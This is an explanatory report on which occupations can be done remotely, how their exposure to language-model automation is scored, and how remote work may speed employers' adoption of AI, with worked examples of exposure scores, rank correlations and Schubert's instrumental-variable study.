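# Remote Work, Automation and Physically Tied Jobs: Which Work Is More Exposed, and What Follows for Workers Who Must Change Jobs

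## What does it mean for a job to be remotable, exposed to AI, or tied to a place?

Remote work is work that people do away from their employer's premises, usually at home with a computer and an internet connection. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time US workers did any work at home on an average day. In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 35% of respondents to one US survey worked entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020) cite both figures in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* The jobs that moved were largely *information-processing work*, also called knowledge work, whose inputs and outputs are mainly text, numbers, images, code or speech. *Physically tied work* must be done at a particular place because it involves handling objects or attending to people there.

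Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also take in and produce text and code, which makes two older claims about information-processing work less certain. One is that the work is no longer tied to a place. An accountant whose city floods can work from somewhere else, so the job is protected from shocks that hit one location, such as a plant closure, a disaster or a lockdown. The other is that the results still depend on human judgement, because somebody must decide what to do, whether the results are good enough, and who is responsible for them.

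A job can need a particular place, a person, both or neither. A nurse who sets up ventilators on an acute ward has to be at the bedside, and the work needs a person. Moving a windshield into place on a car assembly line has to happen at the plant but doesn't need a person. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) lists it among the tasks that workers "used to perform". An allergist who takes a patient's history by video and prescribes an antihistamine could work from any city, but a doctor still makes the final decision. A data entry keyer's work, copying figures from documents into a database, doesn't need an office and increasingly doesn't need a person. The AI company Anthropic reported in March 2026 that there was already significant automated use of its Claude models for that occupation's main task.

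The keyer could work from home if head office flooded, but software could still take over the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be the ones that people can do from home.

### Occupations, tasks and O\*NET

Few jobs fit entirely into one of those four categories. Economists therefore break an occupation into *tasks*, the activities that make it up. For example, AI can grade a class's homework for a teacher but cannot manage the classroom.

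The standard list of tasks for the United States is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and more than 19,000 task statements. The statements link to about 2,000 "detailed work activities", which are grouped into 41 very general ones. Much of the content comes from workers in the occupations and from occupational experts.

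One work activity in the database, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a gambling cage worker who cashes cheques at a casino window and an online merchant who e-mails a customer to confirm an order. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives this pair as a reason to look at the more detailed level of tasks, since only the cage worker has to be there in person.

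The database describes American jobs, but the same job title can cover different work in another country. It lists tasks separately, without showing how they relate to one another. It has also had no direct question about remote work, so researchers have had to infer the answer from other questions. A future release will measure remote work as a job condition, according to a September 2026 report announced on O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

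### Which jobs people could do at home

*Remotable* work is work that people could do away from the employer's premises, whether or not they do. Dingel and Neiman estimated how much work is remotable by using answers to two O\*NET questionnaires to rule out any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions. About 25 people in the median occupation had answered the questionnaires.

Seven of the conditions concern the setting. An occupation drops out if the average respondent

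- uses e-mail less than once a month;
- deals with violent people at least once a week;
- faces disease or infection at least once a week;
- risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week;
- spends most of the time walking or running;
- spends most of the time in protective or safety equipment;

or if most respondents work outdoors every day. The other eight concern what the worker does. An occupation drops out if respondents rate any of these as very important: general physical activity, handling objects, controlling machines, operating vehicles or equipment, working directly with the public, repairing mechanical equipment, repairing electronic equipment, or inspecting equipment, structures or materials.

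The economists then matched the occupations that can be done from home to official counts of jobs and wages. These occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and about 46% of all wages, because jobs that people can do at home typically pay more. They included every computer and mathematical job, 88% of jobs in business and finance, and 65% in office and administrative support. They included 5% of jobs among healthcare practitioners and none in construction or food service.

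Most exclusions look safe because most of the excluded jobs fail several conditions at once. Occupations excluded by a single condition hold only 14% of employment, and that condition is most often working with the public. The errors cluster around this kind of contact. Telephone operators and travel agents are classified as impossible to do at home, although both economists judged the opposite when reviewing the list by hand. Childcare workers are classified as able to work at home, as are 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers. Reclassifying the teachers would lower the 37% estimate by about six points.

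Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound, because their conditions rule out only jobs that are impossible to do from home, not those that are merely awkward to do there. *Who and how many can work from home?* had online workers judge occupations from descriptions of their tasks, and estimated that about 38% of jobs in Norway can be done from home, with bounds of 24% and 51%. The research group Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O\*NET. It rated 34% of tasks as remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group. Epoch AI attributes the gap between its 13% and Dingel and Neiman's 37% to the pandemic, which temporarily lowered people's standards for an adequate remote service. That seems right, and it suggests reading the 37% as the share of jobs that could continue from home in an emergency, some with a loss of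 quality, and that the share that could be done from home equally well is smaller.

A job that can't be done remotely can still move. Textile workers have to be in the factory, but the factory can move to another country. Physically tied work therefore needs a physical site, which may not be where today's workers live.

### How an exposure score is built

*AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, are the usual starting point. Human annotators and GPT-4 gave each task one of three labels:

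- **E1**, direct exposure: a language model on its own could cut the time the task takes by at least half, at equal quality.
- **E2**, exposure through software: the model alone could not do that, but an application built on top of it could.
- **E0**, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or the quality drops. Tasks that need hands, or a great deal of contact in person, go here.

An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. The half mark reflects the extra investment that building the software takes. O\*NET sorts an occupation's tasks into core and supplemental, and core tasks count double. With $s_t$ for the score of task $t$ and $w_t$ for its weight, the occupation's exposure is

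$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t w_t s_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

This example uses a shortened list of five tasks for an allergist. The label for prescribing comes from Eloundou and colleagues; the other four tasks are illustrations, labelled by the same rules.

| Task | Weight | Label | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine patients in the clinic | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out skin tests | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 |
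| Prescribe medication | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Write referral letters | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translate leaflets for patients | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | | | 3 |

Exposure is 3 divided by 8, or 37.5%. Counting only the E1 tasks would give a lower bound of 25%, and counting the E2 tasks in full would give an upper bound of 50%. The researchers report all three versions, with the first as the middle estimate.

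The team rated the prescribing task E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, while the final decision still needs a person's judgement and knowledge. A task can therefore be exposed to AI and still depend on human judgement, so a high score is no evidence that the doctor has become unnecessary.

The weights also don't measure hours, so if skin tests fill the allergist's afternoons, 37.5% overstates how much of the working day AI could affect. And an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores 50%, the same as one that is half E1 and half E0, although one good piece of software could change every task in the first and would leave half of those in the second unchanged.

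Under the middle version, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Human annotators rated survey researchers the most exposed, at 84%, with writers and interpreters just behind. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks.

The scores are more reliable for broad groups of occupations than for any single one. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the ratings behind the middle version, and the annotators knew more about language models than about most of the jobs. The 2023 ratings are also probably too low by now for desk work, because the annotators had to imagine a model that could process only 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year.

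### Routine work, and how the ranking changed

For two decades, the standard account identified different workers as the most exposed. Autor, Levy and Murnane defined a task as *routine* if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Routine tasks included manual work, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, and clerical work, such as bookkeepers' calculations and telephone operators' communications. Driving through city traffic was not routine, because nobody knew how to write down the rules. Neither was solving new problems or persuading people, tasks that in 2003 did "not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". Computers made workers who did these problem-solving and persuasive tasks more valuable, by giving a lawyer better searches or a manager fresher market data, an effect economists call *complementarity*. US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted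 this account. From the 1970s, work shifted away from routine tasks, with the shift concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest.

Much of the work that had seemed safe from automation became exposed once language models could learn it from examples, without anyone writing the rules first. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, compares two sets of exposure scores with wages. The scores Frey and Osborne published in 2017, based on what machine-learning experts then thought computers could do, have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so low-paid workers looked most at risk. The scores by Eloundou and colleagues have a correlation of +0.42, so higher-paid workers tend to look more exposed.

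The newer scores only partly reverse the older ranking. With other measures held constant, they rise with an occupation's routine clerical content and fall with its routine manual content. Bookkeeping is exposed on both the older and newer measures. Writers and financial analysts are now also rated as exposed. Assembly workers no longer are, because a language model cannot do physical work, but the newer scores don't measure how robots may affect their jobs.

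### Exposure, automation and displacement

Suppose the allergist's clinic is considering software that writes referral letters. Writing those letters was exposed to AI before anyone at the clinic had heard of the software. *Automation* happens when the clinic buys the software and uses it to write the letters. *Displacement* happens if the clinic then employs fewer people, but it might instead see more patients with the same staff.

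The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes its own exposure ratings, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which place occupations in four groups relative to one another. The bureau states that the categories do not estimate how many workers AI will replace or how likely employers are to adopt it, and that they do not distinguish between AI that automates work and AI that helps the worker.

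Actual use of AI can fall well short of exposure. Anthropic compared the 2023 ratings with what people did with Claude at work. Authorizing drug refills, for instance, is rated fully exposed, but the company had not seen Claude do it. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory help with 94% of tasks, and Claude covered 33%. The true gap is narrower because people also use other companies' models. Of the tasks that appeared in the usage data, 97% were ones that the 2023 team had rated as feasible for a language model.

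Automation does not necessarily displace workers either, because it can lower costs and so raise demand enough to keep them all employed. Employment grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI was most applicable, according to slides from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, although most of that period came before capable models. Past experience with *offshoring*, in which employers move work to people in another country, gives better reason for caution about predicting job losses from exposure. A well-known attempt to measure offshoring risk classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

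Displacement also leaves out some losses. It covers only people who lose a job because their employer's staff no longer do the work. If an employer stops hiring juniors but dismisses nobody, no one is displaced, even though people looking for a first job have fewer openings.

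## Are the jobs that can be done from home the same jobs that AI can do?

The jobs are mostly the same. Occupations whose tasks a language model can speed up tend to be ones that people can do from home, and jobs that need somebody on site tend to have low exposure to AI. Perhaps one occupation in five is an exception, and these exceptions help explain why remote work and AI exposure usually go together.

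### How closely the two rankings agree

Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by exposure to AI and by how often their job postings offered remote work, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two. They took the AI exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. They measured remote work as the share of each occupation's postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered one or more days of it, using postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

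A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It runs from 1, when the orders are identical, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other. To calculate it, a researcher replaces each occupation's score with its place in the list, so it no longer matters that one score counts advertisements and the other counts tasks. With $d_i$ for the gap between occupation $i$'s two places, $n$ for the number of occupations, and no ties,

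$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here is the calculation for five occupations, with invented places:

| Occupation | Place on remote work | Place on AI exposure | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Accountants | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Receptionists | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Electricians | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 4 |

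The correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, close to the real figure.

No occupation in the example moves more than one place, but ranks can differ much more in a list of 683. When Lambert and Schindler fitted a straight line through the scores themselves, remote work accounted for only half of the variation in exposure. If both scores followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.77 would put about 21% of occupations, or roughly 145 of the 683, in the upper half of one list and the lower half of the other. The bell curve is a simplifying assumption, so this count is only a rough guide.

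Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians, janitors and construction labourers are near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler excluded education, protective services and three other groups, partly because hiring there is often centralized. As a result, neither list includes teachers, one of the largest groups of workers for whom the answer is unclear.

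Part of the overlap comes from how researchers score jobs. In the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, tasks that require handling objects count as unexposed to AI. Such tasks also keep many jobs on site, so a roofer scores low on both AI exposure and remote work almost by definition. The link is more direct in *US Job Market Visualizer*, an online tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model scores 342 US occupations from 0 to 10. Karpathy instructs the model to give 7 or above to any job that a person can do entirely from a home office on a computer, so the scores would match remote work almost regardless of what AI could do. He offers the tool as a way to explore data and warns that it is not a serious economic publication.

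The correlation of 0.77 is harder to dismiss, because its remote-work measure records what employers offered and does not depend on O\*NET's task descriptions. Lambert and Schindler also found that other measures of remote work and AI exposure correlate about as strongly. The two have a real cause in common, since physical work such as laying shingles cannot be done by a language model or from home.

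### The link across occupations and cities

In a preliminary draft, *Remote Work and AI*, Gallacher (2024) had already found the link with different measures. He combines Dingel and Neiman's yes-or-no classification of remotable occupations with an exposure score by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which is based on abilities instead of tasks. They linked applications of AI to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, then combined the links into one number, from about −2 to 2.

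Because each occupation is either remotable or not, Gallacher fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes. For 646 occupations, with $A$ for the exposure score, the result was

$$P(\text{remotable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-1.14\,+\,2.11A)}}$$

An occupation with an exposure score of 0 has a 24% chance of being one that can be done from home. The chance is 73% at a score of 1 and 4% at a score of −1.

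AI exposure and remotability are more closely related when averaged over whole cities. Across 396 US cities, AI exposure accounts for 81% of the variation in how much of the work can be done remotely (an R-squared of 0.81), compared with 75% across the 22 major occupation groups and 72% across 247 industries. But the city result adds the least information, because a city's two scores are averages of the same national occupation scores, weighted by the city's mix of jobs. Any city with many office jobs therefore scores high on both. Averaging also hides exceptions, because a city's lawyers and receptionists can offset one another. The occupation-level results are more useful for someone choosing an occupation.

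### Whether AI would help the worker or replace them

Remotable jobs could be highly exposed and still safe, if AI mainly made the people in them more productive. Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund proposed an index in 2023 to separate that case from replacement. They call it θ (theta), and they built it from O\*NET's ratings in six areas:

- communication, such as face-to-face discussion and public speaking;
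- responsibility for results and for other people's health;
- physical conditions, such as outdoor work and closeness to other people;
- how serious errors are, and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions;
- how far the work is unstructured, as opposed to routine;
- how much education and training the job requires.

The average of these, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the occupation's complementarity. The economists then used it to discount the exposure score $A$:

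$$C = A \times \left[1 - (\theta - \theta_{\min})\right]$$

Here $\theta_{\min}$ is the lowest θ of any occupation, and $C$ is the exposure that remains after the discount, a measure of how far AI might substitute for the worker. If $\theta_{\min}$ were 0.3, an occupation with a θ of 0.5 would keep 80% of its exposure, and one with a θ of 0.7 would keep 60%.

The index depends on assumptions about society as well as technology. Pizzinelli and colleagues assume that people will want a human in charge of grave decisions and face-to-face work, and that workers with more training are better placed to use AI. A judge and a court clerk may read the same documents, but the public is likely to insist that the judge sign the ruling. That is a plausible forecast, but it could be wrong. If patients came to accept a diagnosis from software, the index for doctors would be too high even though O\*NET's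 description of their work had not changed. The index also weights its six areas equally, a choice that no data on actual job losses supports or contradicts.

Gallacher added this index to his regression. On its own, θ had no clear relation to remote work, but among occupations with equal exposure, the more complementary ones were less likely to be remotable, with a coefficient of −3.82. At an exposure score of 1, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the chance that an occupation is remotable from 79% to 63%. The coefficient was −6.21 when he also held annual income constant, and −8.32 with hourly income. He gives customer service and surgery as examples. Much of customer service can be done remotely and may be fully automated by AI, while surgeons have to be in the room and AI may help them with planning.

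There are two reasons to treat this finding with caution. First, the negative link is missing from most of the aggregated data. It is statistically indistinguishable from zero across the 22 major groups, and across cities the relation is positive until he accounts for income. The more serious problem is that θ rises when a job involves outdoor work or closeness to other people, which are also reasons a job cannot be done from home, so some of the negative link comes from how the measures are built.

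Gallacher notes that an earlier study of Japan, by Baldwin and Okubo, suggested the opposite, that remote work and automation are complements. Its data came from the pandemic and its automation ratings from before generative AI, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, many of the conditions that economists expect to keep a human in a job depend on being there in person, and remote workers have fewer of them to rely on.

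### Remotable tasks and remotable jobs

The overlap described so far is between whole occupations. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, used GPT-4o to label individual tasks, and it classed 34% of them as remotable. Only 13% of occupations had five main tasks that were all remotable, and the share rises to 18% when only the top three tasks are counted.

Much of that drop comes from requiring all five of an occupation's main tasks to be remotable. If remotable tasks were spread randomly across occupations, about 0.5% of occupations ($0.34^5$) would meet that requirement. If every occupation were either wholly remotable or not remotable at all, about 34% would. The actual figure of 13% lies between the two because remotable tasks cluster heavily in certain occupations, but many occupations mix them with work that must be done in person.

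The same reasoning helps explain the gap between Barnett's 13% and Dingel and Neiman's 37%. Besides the looser standards of the pandemic, the two figures count different things. The 37% is a share of jobs, so an occupation with a million workers counts a hundred times as much as one with ten thousand, while Barnett counted each occupation once. His test is also closer to the question of automation, because he wanted to know which work AI agents that operate a computer might soon take over. His labels are less certain than his arithmetic, because he checked only a small random sample by hand.

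Which figure to use depends on whether the question is about relocation or automation. A worker can move away from the office only if the whole job can be done remotely, so one regular on-site duty is enough to prevent it. Employers can automate one task at a time, so the third of tasks that can be done remotely matters even in occupations where everyone still commutes.

### Four combinations, and a check against official ratings

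Together, the two measures give four combinations. Positions in this table are relative. Lawyers, for example, have many tasks that AI can speed up, but they rank higher on remote work than on exposure.

| | More exposed to AI | Less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More remotable** | Software developers, accountants | Lawyers |
| **Less remotable** | Receptionists | Electricians, janitors |

Lambert and Schindler's rankings support where the developers, accountants, electricians and janitors are placed. Lawyers and receptionists are placed by judgement, based on what their jobs involve. Lawyers can research, draft and advise clients from home, but they also negotiate, argue cases and take responsibility for their advice, and a language model saves less time on those tasks. Software can answer calls, book appointments and pass on messages, but receptionists also greet visitors in person.

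The US government's AI exposure ratings allow a partial check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published them in August 2026 with its *Employment Projections* (2026), sorting jobs into four groups from low to very high exposure. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the bureau combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do in theory, and two use records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Including actual use is an advantage over the 2023 ratings, although the records cover only two companies' products.

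The bureau put 206 of 831 occupations, close to a quarter, in the top category, according to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026). They include software developers, accountants, management analysts, data scientists, financial managers and human resources specialists. These jobs are done largely at a computer, which fits the upper left of the table.

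Jobs that cannot be done from home tend to have low exposure to AI. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners, who all have to work on site, among the bureau's low-exposure examples. For the building trades, Nordqvist cites a comparison of seven exposure measures by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. There was strong agreement across the measures that plumbers had minimal exposure, and construction and maintenance jobs scored relatively low. The bureau's low-exposure category also includes non-manual occupations that are well paid and growing fast, such as physician assistants and optometrists.

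The Budget Lab also found that the seven measures disagreed more about jobs near the top of the ranking, so lawyers' rank is less certain than electricians'. A score based on abilities, like the one Gallacher used, would probably rate lawyers higher than a score based on tasks, because reading and writing are abilities that language models have. Karpathy's prompt gives paralegals as an example of very high exposure (8 to 9 out of 10), so even within a law firm, exposure may depend on who does the drafting.

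Among the bureau's examples, the workers most like receptionists are customer service representatives, whose exposure the bureau rates as very high. Both spend much of the day answering the public's questions, and software can take over that task whether the worker is at home or at a front desk.

Occupations in the top exposure category may grow or shrink. The bureau rates both customer service and web development as very highly exposed, but projects that between 2025 and 2035 customer service employment will fall by 5%, a loss of 141,800 jobs, while the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. More than 100 of the 206 occupations in that category have median pay of at least $75,000 a year and are projected to grow. Similarly, in Gallacher's draft, AI exposure, complementarity and remotability together explained only about 1% of the differences in employment growth between occupations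 from 2022 to 2023. That was before capable AI agents, so it is weak evidence about the years since.

### Why some jobs are high on one measure only

Receptionists and lawyers are exceptions because the two measures combine a job's tasks in different ways. If a receptionist had five equally weighted tasks and software could do four of them on its own, the exposure score would be 80%. But the fifth task, greeting the public, would alone rule out working from home under Dingel and Neiman's conditions.

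Working on-site may therefore protect receptionists less than it seems to. Visitors still need somebody to greet them, but an employer who automates the calls and bookings could have a security guard or an office manager do the greeting. Conversely, a task that can be done remotely is not necessarily easy for AI. Lawyers can do nearly all of their work by video, including the parts that a client would not yet leave to software.

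Some exceptions are mistakes in the data. Dingel and Neiman's conditions wrongly rule out remote work for telephone operators and travel agents, who would belong with software developers if their exposure to AI is high. Childcare workers, whom the conditions wrongly count as able to work from home, belong with electricians because AI cannot perform their main duties. Because of errors like these, scores built on the conditions probably overstate the number of true exceptions.

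## Why would work that can be done at a distance be easier to automate?

Jobs that can be done remotely and jobs exposed to AI might overlap only because neither kind involves much physical work. Some economists go further and argue that moving a job out of the office changes how people do it, in ways that make it easier to automate later. If so, two workers with the same job title could face different risks because one's employer went remote and the other's did not.

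### Records, parts and output

Suppose an insurer employs adjusters to decide claims for water damage. In the office, an adjuster opens a letter, asks a nearby colleague whether a slow leak counts, and decides the claim with a supervisor close by. Once everyone works from home, the adjuster picks up the claim from a digital queue, asks the colleague in a chat message, and enters the decision and the reason for it in a form.

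These records turn some *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, into *codified knowledge*, which others can learn from a text. Software can then read requests it would have no access to if people only spoke them, and the company can use thousands of old cases to adapt a general language model to its own work. Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), give the example of a company that wants a customer service bot and already has its customers' real questions and examples of good answers.

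Some employers now collect such records deliberately. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company argued that agents meant to use computers need real examples of people using them. After more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool, Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

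Office work may be getting closer to remote work in how easily it can be automated. Staff are under growing pressure to communicate in ways that AI can harvest, in meetings as well as chats, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). Software can read the transcript of a conference-room meeting as easily as that of a video call.

Remote teams also divide work differently. An adjuster at home can't count on a colleague being free at the same moment, so the team might split each claim, with one person checking the policy, another estimating the repair, and a third writing to the customer. Each part starts with a written input and ends with a file, so the insurer can give one part to a contractor or a program without changing the rest.

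Employers have often rearranged work before automating it. Frey and Osborne point out that lamplighting was automated without a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Electric street lights first reduced the job to turning a switch on each lamp, which even children could do, and later substations controlled the lights from a distance. An estimate of which tasks a machine could do in the original job would have missed this.

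Finally, a supervisor who can't see the adjusters has to judge them by claims settled and errors made, and the insurer can test software against the same numbers. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that thousands of employers use monitoring technology that spread during the pandemic, some of it to collect task completion rates. One clinic recorded how many patients its pharmacist saw and how long each visit took, and her managers then told her to keep the visits shorter. But a count of appointments doesn't show which patients had complicated conditions or needed an interpreter, so software judged by that count could look better than it is. This kind of measurement is also less specific to remote work, since the pharmacist met her patients at a clinic, and many of the monitoring tools track where workers are instead of what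 they produce.

### The shipping container and the crane

In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), the economist David Deming compares the shift to remote work with the introduction of shipping containers. Before 1956, ships carried goods in crates or as loose cargo, which took a lot of labour to load. Then the American trucking businessman Malcolm McLean began to ship goods in metal boxes of equal size, which ports could move, stack and track with increasingly automated systems. Deming argues that remote work standardized office routines in the same way, through customer service tickets, shared documents and chat threads, and he compares AI to the crane that moves the containers.

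As the comparison implies, companies created most of these records before generative AI was widely available, and for unrelated reasons. Deming cites JPMorgan Chase's 2020 letter to shareholders, which describes a multi-year programme to modernize the bank's technology. The shift to remote work has also lasted. People in the United States worked from home on 5% of workdays in 2019, more than 60% during the pandemic and 25% in May 2026.

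A crane only has to grip the outside of a shipping container, but software that decides an insurance claim has to deal with the claim's contents, and claims differ. Standard tickets make it easier to send work to an AI system, but they don't make the system any better at the work. The container argument therefore gives a reason why employers might try AI on remote jobs first, but it is little help in estimating how many of those jobs AI could take over.

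### What keeps its value in person

In 2013, Frey and Osborne judged that jobs requiring social intelligence were safe from automation. Ten years later, they revised that judgement for work done through a screen, writing that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated".

One argument starts from the fact that language models don't have bodies. Everything a remote worker receives and sends passes through a computer as text, sound or images, and a program could in principle receive and send the same things. Someone who works face to face also offers a presence that builds trust. Frey and Osborne cite research finding that some doctors are much better than others at persuading patients to take life-saving medicines, and personal trust probably contributes to that skill. When venture capital investors went remote in the pandemic, they made up for the lack of face-to-face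 impressions by relying on partners they already knew.

The two researchers expected firms to automate one-off transactions first and to keep people for long-standing relationships. They noted that Amazon gave leading brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI for smaller contracts. They predicted that the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators would disappear.

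The economist Nick Bloom made a similar forecast in an interview with Fortune (2023). He thought fully remote, relatively low-level work, such as call centres, data entry and payroll, was at real risk within three to five years. The three-year mark passed in August 2026. He thought people who worked partly in the office were almost certainly safe for now.

People can have a lasting relationship without meeting in person, but this argument treats the two as the same. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) finds that 29% of US job postings for mental health counsellors, whose work depends on trust, offered remote work in the year to September 2024, the fifth-highest share among sizeable occupations. Counsellors were not among the 20 occupations whose postings most often mentioned generative AI. The relationship itself may protect some remote work from automation, even if the two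 people never meet in person.

Frey and Osborne also doubted that larger models alone would add much to what AI could do in 2023. AI has since improved more than they forecast, so "potentially" now covers many more tasks than it did then.

### Did remote hiring lead firms to adopt AI?

Gregor Schubert, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether remote work itself speeds up the adoption of AI. His idea of an "organizational technology ladder" is that adopting one technology makes it easier for a company to adopt the next.

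His data come from Lightcast, a company that collects nearly all online job postings in the United States. For 87,032 firms, he measured the share of full-time postings that offered remote or hybrid work from January 2021 through September 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. He then measured the share that mentioned generative AI tools or skills between October 2023 and September 2024.

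Firms that hired more remote workers mentioned AI more often. That alone proves little, because their jobs may suit both technologies, or their managers may like new tools. Schubert therefore used competition for staff, which pushed some firms towards remote work for reasons unrelated to AI. A firm that recruits in a city where many other employers can offer remote work has to match them or lose workers, but it can do so only if its own staff can do their jobs from home.

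Economists call such an outside push an *instrumental variable*. For firm $f$, Schubert calculated

$$Z_f = \left(\sum_m \phi_{fm} T_m\right) \times T_f$$

where $\phi_{fm}$ is the share of the firm's 2019 hiring that took place in city $m$, $T_m$ is the average remotability of that city's postings on Dingel and Neiman's classification, and $T_f$ is the same average for the firm's own postings. Here are invented figures for firms that each hire in a single city:

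| | Insurer, 80% remotable | Hospital chain, 20% remotable |
|---|---|---|
| City with 60% remotable postings | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| City with 40% remotable postings | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Difference between cities | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Schubert's regression also controls separately for the city average and the firm average, because office-heavy cities may adopt AI faster in general and insurers may adopt it faster than hospitals. The estimate then comes from how much more pressure an office-heavy city puts on the insurer than on the hospital chain.

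He ran a second version comparing occupations within the same firm, adjusting for how often each occupation's postings mention AI across all firms. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of a 10-percentage-point increase in remote hiring on the share of postings that mention generative AI.

| Estimate | Across firms | Across occupations within firms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, no instrument | 0.035 | 0.005 |
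| Main instrument | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Main instrument, without technology firms | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Alternative instrument, based on commuting times | 0.46 | 1.08 |

On average, only 0.09% of a firm's postings mentioned generative AI, so an effect of 0.4 percentage points is more than four times the average. The result within firms matters most for the argument. Adventurous managers might adopt every new technology, but that would not explain why AI mentions rose more in a company's remote jobs than in its other jobs.

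The main threat to the method is that office-heavy cities may also have more AI specialists, whom an insurer would find more useful than a hospital would. Schubert dropped San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, and the effect remained. He also found no relation between the remote hiring predicted by his instrument and changes in firms' AI hiring from 2017 to 2019, before the pandemic. The same check within firms had too little data to be informative.

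The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Using the instrument makes the estimate about 12 times larger than a simple comparison does across firms, and about 140 times larger within them. Schubert's explanation is that firms that choose remote work freely tend to be less likely to adopt AI. Thin data probably contribute too. The median pairing of a firm and an occupation had only two postings in the final year, and if the earlier years were similar, many of the remote shares are mostly noise, which pulls the simple comparison towards zero. The instrument is also much weaker within firms, where it only just passes the usual test of strength.

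### Firms that called their staff back

The response was larger at firms that required staff to spend time in the office, where a 10-point increase in remote hiring raised AI mentions by about 1.0 point, compared with 0.4 at other firms. Schubert interprets a return-to-office mandate as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and AI as a way to reduce the firm's dependence on it. JPMorgan Chase, the bank in Deming's example, is also one of Schubert's cases. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, reportedly told staff that remote work "slows down decision-making".

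Two details weaken this interpretation. First, Schubert could identify mandates only at companies he could match to Compustat, a database made up mainly of listed companies, and he counted every other firm as having no mandate. Fewer than 1% of the firms are in the mandate group, and they are probably much larger than the others, so size may explain part of the gap. Second, firms with mandates did not direct AI towards their more remote jobs any more than other firms did, which looks more like a company-wide investment in AI than a plan to replace remote staff.

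### When remote work raises the payoff from AI

Schubert's model shows that the effect could have gone the other way. Remote work gives a firm some extra output on each task that people still do, because they save time on commuting, but it makes coordination worse. Generative AI then takes over some of those tasks. Remote work strengthens the case for adopting AI if

$$\omega S + g\rho D > g r$$

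Here $S$ is what the firm invested in technology for remote work, and $\omega$ is the fraction it can reuse for AI. AI takes over $g$ tasks, with a time saving of $r$ on each. The coordination loss is $\rho$, and $D$ is how much the tasks depend on good decisions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $S$ is 0.2 and half of it is reusable, saving the firm 0.10. AI takes over two tasks, each with a time saving of 0.10 and a coordination loss, $\rho D$, of 0.06. The left side is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.20, so the remote firm has slightly more reason to adopt AI than an office firm. If it could reuse nothing, the left side would fall to 0.12 and the remote firm would have less reason than the office firm, because its home workers were already productive on those tasks and replacing them would gain less.

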